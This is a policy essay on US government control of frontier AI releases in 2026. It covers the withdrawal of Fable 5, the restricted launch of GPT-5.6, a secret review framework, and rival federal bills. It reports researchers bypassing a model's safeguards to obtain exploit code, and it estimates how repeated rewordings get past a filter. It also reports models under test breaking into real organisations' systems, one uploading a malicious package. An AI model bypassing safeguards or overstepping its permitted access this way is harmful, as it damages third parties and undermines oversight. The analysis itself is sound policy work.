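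The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the public may wait much longer than 30 days, because the government's 30 days come before the partner phase. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for 63 days before Fable 5 came out. A company that gave the government 30 days and its partners another 63 would release its model to the public about three months after it was ready. That is half the six-month lead CAISI measured in June, although most of the wait would be the company's own choice.

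Trump had called off the signing of an earlier draft of this order in May over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China, according to Just Security, an online journal of national-security law. That draft allowed the government 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14 (BGR, a lobbying firm, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). Concern about competition with China may therefore have helped cut the possible delay from 90 days to 30, but it did not prevent the government's action ten days later.

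### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

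The department used export controls, the laws that also restrict chip sales to China. Its letter was an "is informed" notice, which officials use to tell a single company that it needs a licence for something other companies can still do without one. Such notices are common for chips. It is less clear that they can cover a chatbot because, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains, nobody has settled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

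The government acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight models tested could reproduce the exploit code, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the marginal risk from this technique, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, was close to zero.

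Anthropic stood to gain from that result, and its first statement mentioned only minor, previously known flaws, not the exploit code. The government could also argue that the bypass itself was dangerous, because if Amazon could get past the classifiers for a harmless task, someone else might do so for a harmful one. The British institute's progress gave some reason to worry about this. But according to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the original and the revised safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the original safeguards, it is hard to see why the model had to go offline before anyone had finished checking.

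White House officials say they were forced to issue the order. One told Politico it was "a last resort after begging them for hours" to cooperate, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The administration had also tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing the model, according to an Axios report quoted by 9to5Mac. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking officials to lift the restrictions.

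Anthropic and the administration were already fighting in court over the Defense Department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". Some observers therefore suspected a grudge, but the public evidence doesn't establish the motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the order "arbitrary" and says it is hard to tell whether the reason was safety or dislike of Anthropic. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis says the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern, a disproportionate response, or both.

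Commerce let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but stopped harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to its most advanced models, staff to work with official testers, and computing power for joint research. These promises go far beyond fixing one bypass, and the June order had described early access as voluntary.

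### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed. On 26 June, the day it had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, it gave the model to about 20 organisations, which it didn't name.

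The company objected in public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. Sam Altman accepted that extensive safety testing was reasonable but wrote, as teiss reports, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." (Anthropic had picked its own customers for Mythos, so a company can ration access just as secretively as a government.)

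OpenAI's own tests had put the strongest version, Sol, below the hacking ability the company calls critical. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't complete a working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that tests can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. CAISI did further testing while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 13 days late.

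OpenAI said government leaders had given it a green light. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. Both statements may be accurate, because OpenAI had no legal duty to wait but had just seen the government shut down a competitor that had reportedly refused a similar request.

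In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Adam Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing. He argues that together the steps do, because the president now effectively decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. His case became stronger in July, when two people told CNBC that the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models. CNBC's article, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also includes a White House denial.

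However, there are only two cases, and "licensing" suggests a routine that every developer has to follow. The events of June were less predictable. Anthropic released a model after weeks of testing with the government but could no longer offer it three days later, while OpenAI had to wait before its launch.

### Rules that only some companies have read

The framework required by the order was ready by 1 August, but the White House didn't publish it. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Officials cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by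 other laws, and internal deliberations.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal journal Lawfare in October, lists basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether a participating company may still share a model with foreign governments. The last uncertainty could affect the British institute, which helped test Fable 5 before its release.

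According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), large developers saw the secret AI review framework in advance, but most open-source developers did not. Fixed compliance costs already favour big companies, and secret criteria favour them further because newcomers can't prepare to meet criteria they haven't seen. Secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect. Conner imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the list of partners is secret, so outsiders couldn't easily tell.

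The government has good reason to keep the framework's hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which abilities worry officials most. These risks don't justify hiding the deadlines, the names of the officials who decide or the way to challenge a decision. A statute could make those public and keep the test questions classified.

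Companies might well find such a statute easier to work under. Uncertainty about rules discourages investment. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by late June the administration's policy changes had some in the industry "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation". Anthropic, which had suffered most from the improvised approach, asked for binding rules that applied equally to all frontier developers. A statute could also be vague, as the GDPR was, but companies could at least read it and ask a court to interpret it.

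The lack of a statute also explains part of what went wrong in June. Martijn Rasser argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that the United States has no trusted process for evaluating frontier models and no proportionate remedy when it finds a problem. An official worried about one bypass could ask Anthropic for help or cut off every foreign user, but had no legal power to order a repair within, say, a week while the model stayed online.

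### What the delays cost

| Decision | Who decided | Main evidence | Way to challenge it | Delay for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview restricted, 7 April | Anthropic | Its own findings on the model's hacking abilities | None outside the company | 63 days, until Fable 5 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn, 12 June | Commerce Department | Amazon's report | Negotiation or a licence application; very limited review by courts | 19 days |
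| GPT-5.6 restricted, 26 June | OpenAI, at the White House's request | OpenAI's tests, then CAISI's | Refusal, at the risk of an order | 13 days |

Anthropic's voluntary restriction lasted almost twice as long as the two government interventions combined. It was also much less disruptive, because nobody had yet built a product on Mythos, whereas Fable 5 disappeared without notice on a Friday evening from a service with hundreds of millions of users.

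Several analysts warned that the government's actions would help China. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, thought they could slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals a victory in developing and selling competing models, while CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, wrote that Chinese competitors were gaining ground. A measurable loss is hard to find. The Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out that summer, but such models take months to build, so the American restrictions can't explain how good they were. The two losses of access lasted 19 and 13 days, about 10 and 7 percent of a six-month lead, and ended when the models came back.

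Two harms could last longer. Foreign customers have learned that Washington can cut off an American model overnight, which gives them a reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model as a backup. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, so it may have slowed the company's research, which a release rule normally wouldn't do.

The benefits are also hard to show. Nobody has identified an attack that the withdrawal prevented, and according to Anthropic's tests, an attacker could have found the same flaws with a model that stayed on sale. CEPA argues that the shutdown mainly hurt cyber defenders, who lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. That may overstate the damage, since the order did not affect Anthropic's other models, presumably including Mythos Preview, which is nearly as capable. Of the three delays, the first is the easiest to justify, because Glasswing members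 could use those nine weeks to repair software before anyone else had a comparable model, though nobody knows how many attacks it prevented.

### Harm before release

All these decisions concerned customers' access, but models also caused incidents during a company's own testing. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which models it was testing broke into real organisations' systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

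Other companies had similar accidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), and Google confirmed that Gemini had done the same (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies*, 2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

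Limiting who can buy a model doesn't prevent this kind of accident, because the people running the model work for the developer or its contractors. Pre-release testing could make such accidents more common, because testers find out whether a model can hack by letting it try. If a government demands more tests, the model has more chances to escape from a badly sealed test environment. Outside testers might still notice that a model behaves recklessly and warn the company before customers have it, but by then the model may already have damaged someone else's system.

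A rule to prevent these accidents would have to apply while developers are still testing a model. It could require them to isolate tests from the internet and to be able to stop tests quickly. OpenAI has since adopted both measures for its frontier training, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The order of 2 June contains no such requirement, and whether European law covers tests inside a laboratory is still disputed.

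## Proposed tests for what may be released and who should supervise it

A model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it, so the first decision about access concerns the developer's own staff. The developer can then widen access in three more steps, each of which leaves it less able to correct a mistake.

| Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | What it can't undo |
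|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff and AI agents | Stop, retrain or delete the model | Damage the model has already done outside |
| Vetted organisations | Read the logs, cut off a user, fix faults before wider release | What those users have already made or learned |
| The public, through a service with safeguards | Tighten the filters, close accounts, withdraw the model | The same, plus any model that others have trained on its answers |
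| Anyone who downloads the weights | Publish a warning or a better version | Any copy that someone has downloaded |

The company can reverse the first three steps only while it keeps control of the weights. A thief who copies the weights can use them as freely as someone who downloads an open-weight model.

An AI model can matter a great deal even if only its developer uses it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes early signs that AI is speeding up its own development, and predicts that this will increase competitive pressure on companies and countries. ARI and its allies therefore asked the Senate to require independent evaluation before internal deployment as well as before release.

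### Public access and public ownership

Public access means that people can use a model, while public ownership means that the state controls it. A government could own a laboratory and keep all its models secret, and a private company can let anyone download its models.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a federal testing programme to give legislators data on advanced AI. Congress would get a detailed recommendation on federal oversight within 360 days. MIRI, a research institute that warns about superintelligence, welcomes the bill. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Energy Department would also assess whether AI could reach superintelligence, and the bill's options for preventing or managing it include nationalisation.

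A single public owner would remove the commercial prize that makes labs hurry in Gan's model, but the rivalry with China would remain. The government would also be supervising itself, though Congress could help with that by giving the supervision to a separate agency. Someone would still have to decide who may use the models.

### Computing power

The simplest test counts the calculations used in training. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European one, and includes those used in any later substantial modification. A company can estimate the total before training starts. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with a trillion parameters reaches the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens of text.

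Computing power is a poor measure of danger, though, and it gets worse as algorithms improve. At the lowest rate of improvement Barnett cites, a factor of three each year, an ability that takes 2 × 10²⁶ calculations today will take fewer than the threshold in about eight months. The July bill has no easy remedy for this. According to the summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the regulator could raise the threshold by rule, but it mentions no power to lower it.

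Defenders of the threshold reply that it only selects which models to examine. It exempts universities and small start-ups at almost no cost, and regulators can then use other tests to decide what happens to the rest. This seems right for general-purpose models at the frontier, but it is much less convincing for a small model trained specifically to hack.

The bill also sets revenue and spending tests, which leave another gap. A developer counts as "large" only if it has both more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending. A lab that had raised and spent $10 billion but sold nothing would have to report serious incidents, but it wouldn't need a published safety framework or an annual audit. Such a lab might be doing the kind of internal work that worries ARI.

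### Dangerous capabilities

A bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety, or one that somebody could modify to do so. The definition does not include computing power. The clause about modification is important for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them.

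This test measures what people actually fear. However, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* points out that nobody can yet say how much testing is enough to call a model safe. A low score may only mean that the testers prompted the model poorly. A company also can't be sure before training whether its model will qualify, which makes planning harder.

A high score on a capability test is much more informative than a low one. If a model takes control of a browser in a laboratory, it can presumably do the same outside, so the test can justify restricting a model even when it can't justify declaring one safe. Tests of hacking also deserve more trust than tests of biology, because testers can attack a copy of a real network but can't responsibly make a pathogen to see whether the instructions work.

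### Marginal risk

Some models are dangerous but add nothing to existing dangers. Anthropic used this argument to defend Fable 5 in June 2026. The July FRONTIER Act includes a version of it, since the act's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available".

However, small steps add up. If each new model is 10 percent more useful to an attacker than the one before, no single release looks serious, yet after ten releases attackers have 2.6 times as much help as they started with. A regulator could prevent this by comparing every model with what people could do on a fixed date, but then it might keep a model from the public when criminals can already download an equivalent.

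A better baseline would include only tools that the regulator can't withdraw, such as foreign models and weights already on the internet. It would exclude American services, since the regulator could restrict those too. American companies could then no longer cite each other's services to justify their own releases, although Chinese releases would still raise the baseline.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a model with hacking skills, a company might argue that the model can't carry out a serious attack, that its filters stop people from using it for one, or that monitoring would catch misuse in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can challenge the weakest one.

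The July FRONTIER Act comes close to this approach. Its licensed auditors, called independent verification organisations, would judge whether the largest developers' precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The standard is vague because an auditor would have to weigh the value of better software tools against a small chance of mass death, and two honest auditors could easily disagree.

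The deeper worry about safety cases is that the developer writes them and wants a particular conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although its makers had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe. Supporters can reply that the document at least showed investigators which hazards its writers had missed. An AI safety case would be more useful if reviewers found such gaps before an accident, which takes time and access to the model.

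### Staged release and the Utah pilot

Staged release replaces one large decision with several smaller ones. Utah began a good example in October 2026, when it let an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes how the supervision loosens:

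1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

In the first stage, the doctor can catch a mistake before it reaches the patient. In the second, the patient may already have used the cream, and in the third, the doctor may never see the case. The risk is tolerable because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

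The number of prescriptions at each stage also determines how much evidence that stage provides. If the first 100 prescriptions contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 500 without an error, the limit falls to 0.6 percent. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 would have only about a 5 percent chance of appearing by then. A scheme like this can therefore find common mistakes but will probably miss rare ones. It also needs an error rate at which supervision tightens again, so that the level of supervision depends on results and not only on the number of patients.

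This is a serious limitation for frontier models. The worst misuse may come from one user in many millions, and that person is unlikely to work at one of a few hundred vetted organisations. An uneventful trial with banks and software companies shows very little about what criminals will do later. Frontier models also have no equivalent of Utah's short list of creams to limit the damage.

The early stage can still be worthwhile because it gives defenders time to make repairs, as it did with Mythos Preview. Testers hired to behave like criminals can supply some of the missing evidence. The developer should say in advance what result would lead to the next stage, since a company under commercial pressure can otherwise find a reason to move on.

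### Downloadable weights

Open-weight models benefit researchers, who can examine a model's internals and repeat an experiment years later without the developer's permission. A hospital can run one on its own computers and keep patients' records there. Start-ups can build on the weights without paying a large competitor or worrying that it will cut them off.

Openness also matters for influence abroad. Since the withdrawal of Fable 5, foreign companies have had a reason to prefer models that Washington can't switch off, and they will build on Chinese models if American companies publish nothing competitive. In Gan's model, full openness would also remove labs' reason to race, though foreign rivals would get the findings too.

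However, a developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has released them. The filters around a public service are not included with the weights, and someone with modest computing power can often train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. If the developer later finds a serious flaw, it can publish a safer version, but an attacker will keep using the old one. Defenders also get the model, which may be enough where repairs are quick, but many hospitals and water companies take months or years to update their systems.

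An American limit on open weights wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models. Its effect could depend on how far those models trail closed ones. The 2026 estimates of that gap from Epoch AI and CAISI range from four to eight months, and the gap in hacking ability may be larger.

Suppose Chinese developers publish the weights of a model with a new hacking ability eight months after an American company first builds one. A ban on publishing the American weights would keep the ability away from most criminals for up to eight months. The ban would only delay access, but eight months of repairs could be very valuable.

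The same ban would achieve almost nothing if the American model were weaker than Kimi K3, because a criminal could download K3 instead. It would still deprive American researchers and start-ups of a useful tool. So there is a good case for restricting only weights that are clearly more dangerous than anything people can already download. Most American open-weight projects could then carry on as before.

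Such a limit would give Chinese companies partial control over American policy, because each dangerous model they published would raise the permitted level. Only a rule shared by both countries could prevent that. The Chinese government might have some interest in one, because criminals can use a downloadable hacking model against Chinese banks as easily as American ones, but it would have to give up some of the influence it has gained from its open models.

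### Four federal proposals

Members of Congress have the three December bills and a draft that Anthropic circulated in October 2026. All four would give the Commerce Department the leading role. They differ most on what happens while the government and a developer disagree.

| Proposal | Approval before release | Who examines the model | How the government stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No | Licensed private auditors | Emergency order by the Commerce Secretary |
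| MONITOR Act | Yes | Independent verification organisations | By refusing approval, among other powers |
| SAFE AI Act draft | No general licence, but models must meet federal standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Order by the Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | No | Evaluators that register themselves | Petition to a federal court |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A developer would have to wait for approval before release, so a staff shortage at the regulator would cause delays.

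Under the other three proposals, a model can go on sale unless somebody stops it, so officials who are short of staff may miss a danger. Such a shortage is a real possibility under the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July bill creates the post of under secretary for AI security in a single line of its definitions, yet the under secretary must write the rules for safety frameworks, license the auditors and decide when to revoke their licences.

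The July FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model before defending the decision at a hearing. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and lasts 90 days, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress gets a copy. These procedures give developers much more protection than Anthropic received in June.

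Anthropic's draft reverses the order of events. The department would have to persuade a court before it could block anything. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out what it would have to show:

- The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
- It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

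No other federal agency could suspend the model. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the judge would not also be required to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

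Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved after the events of June. But both its draft and the July FRONTIER Act require the government to prove its case, and they differ mainly in whether the model stays available during the argument. A mistaken emergency order costs the developer several weeks of sales, while a slow hearing could lead to deaths if the government is right. Given the 45-day limit and the hearing, the FRONTIER Act's approach seems better, at least for imminent dangers. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

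The two texts also treat auditors differently. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves and be paid by the labs they evaluate, as long as their pay didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The July FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to hold a federal licence, and Congress's own auditors would report each year on whether they were independent of the industry. Supporters think private verifiers would attract investment in testing methods that don't yet exist. That could work, but only if strict auditors can find customers.

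The SAFE AI Act draft relies less on this market. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external deployment. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls monitors inside companies one of the most promising suggestions. These evaluators would see problems sooner than an auditor who reads reports. But they might grow too close to the people they work beside, or answer to a president who has a grudge against the company.

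Employees could provide another check, but *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the July FRONTIER Act lacks the whistleblower protections of the earlier Great American AI Act. Without them, a worker who reported a danger to the regulator could lose their job for it.

The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This fits the summer's break-ins during testing, but it wouldn't obviously cover a criminal who deliberately uses a model to do harm. Liability doesn't delay a release, so the race argument has less force against it. It also gives companies a reason to look for dangers that no official has thought of. But it applies only after the harm, and no company could pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

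Only the SAFE draft addresses the speed of AI development. Under it, CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, or the computing power and other resources used to build them, and could require human oversight of the research. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. The race argument is strongest against this provision, because it restricts development and no Chinese company would have to obey it. Gan's results suggest that such a limit could raise the total danger if it slowed the leader at the wrong moment.

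Celeste Maloy, the SAFE draft's Republican sponsor, says companies should have to "show they've done their homework" before wide release (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. At the pace of 2026, several generations of models could be released in that time.

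### One model, five tests

A hypothetical American company has just trained a model using 8 × 10²⁵ calculations. The model completes 30 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack that testers used to test Kimi K3. A competitor already sells a service that completes 28.5 steps on average, and the best downloadable model completes 17. The new model's filters stop 99 percent of forbidden requests.

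The July FRONTIER Act wouldn't cover this model, because its training used slightly too little computing power. Europe's AI Act would, and the company would have to test it and reduce the dangers. A capability test would presumably keep it with vetted users. Marginal risk points the other way for a public service, since the model is only a little better than one already on sale, though it is a strong reason not to publish the weights. (With the stricter baseline suggested above, which leaves out American services, even the public service would look risky.)

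If a filter stops 99 percent of requests, someone who tries 100 different wordings has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through, assuming each attempt is independent. To make its safety case, the company would need to show that it closes accounts long before someone can make that many attempts. It can't make this argument for downloadable weights, which have no accounts to close. Under staged release, defenders would get access first and others would get it later.

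Now suppose that a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally capable model:

| Test | Public service, before the Chinese release | Downloadable weights, before | Downloadable weights, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (10²⁶) | No restriction | No restriction | No restriction |
| Dangerous capability | Vetted users only | No | No |
| Marginal risk, compared with everything available | Yes | No | Yes |
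| Safety case | Yes, if the company closes accounts quickly | No | Only if the case may count the Chinese model |
| Staged release | After a period with defenders | Last, if at all | Sooner |

The result of the capability test doesn't change, because the American model is as dangerous as before. But refusing to publish it now protects hardly anyone, and might do harm if small organisations can't get a good defensive tool while their attackers can. The marginal-risk test handles this situation better, provided that testers have confirmed that the two models are equally good at hacking. Strong general scores like Kimi K3's aren't enough to show this.

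A similar Chinese model that stays secret changes much less. Criminals can't use it, so publishing the American weights would give them a new weapon. But a Chinese intelligence agency might use it, and American defenders would then urgently need the new American model. The company should respond within days by giving it to many more hospitals, utilities and software maintainers than it had planned.
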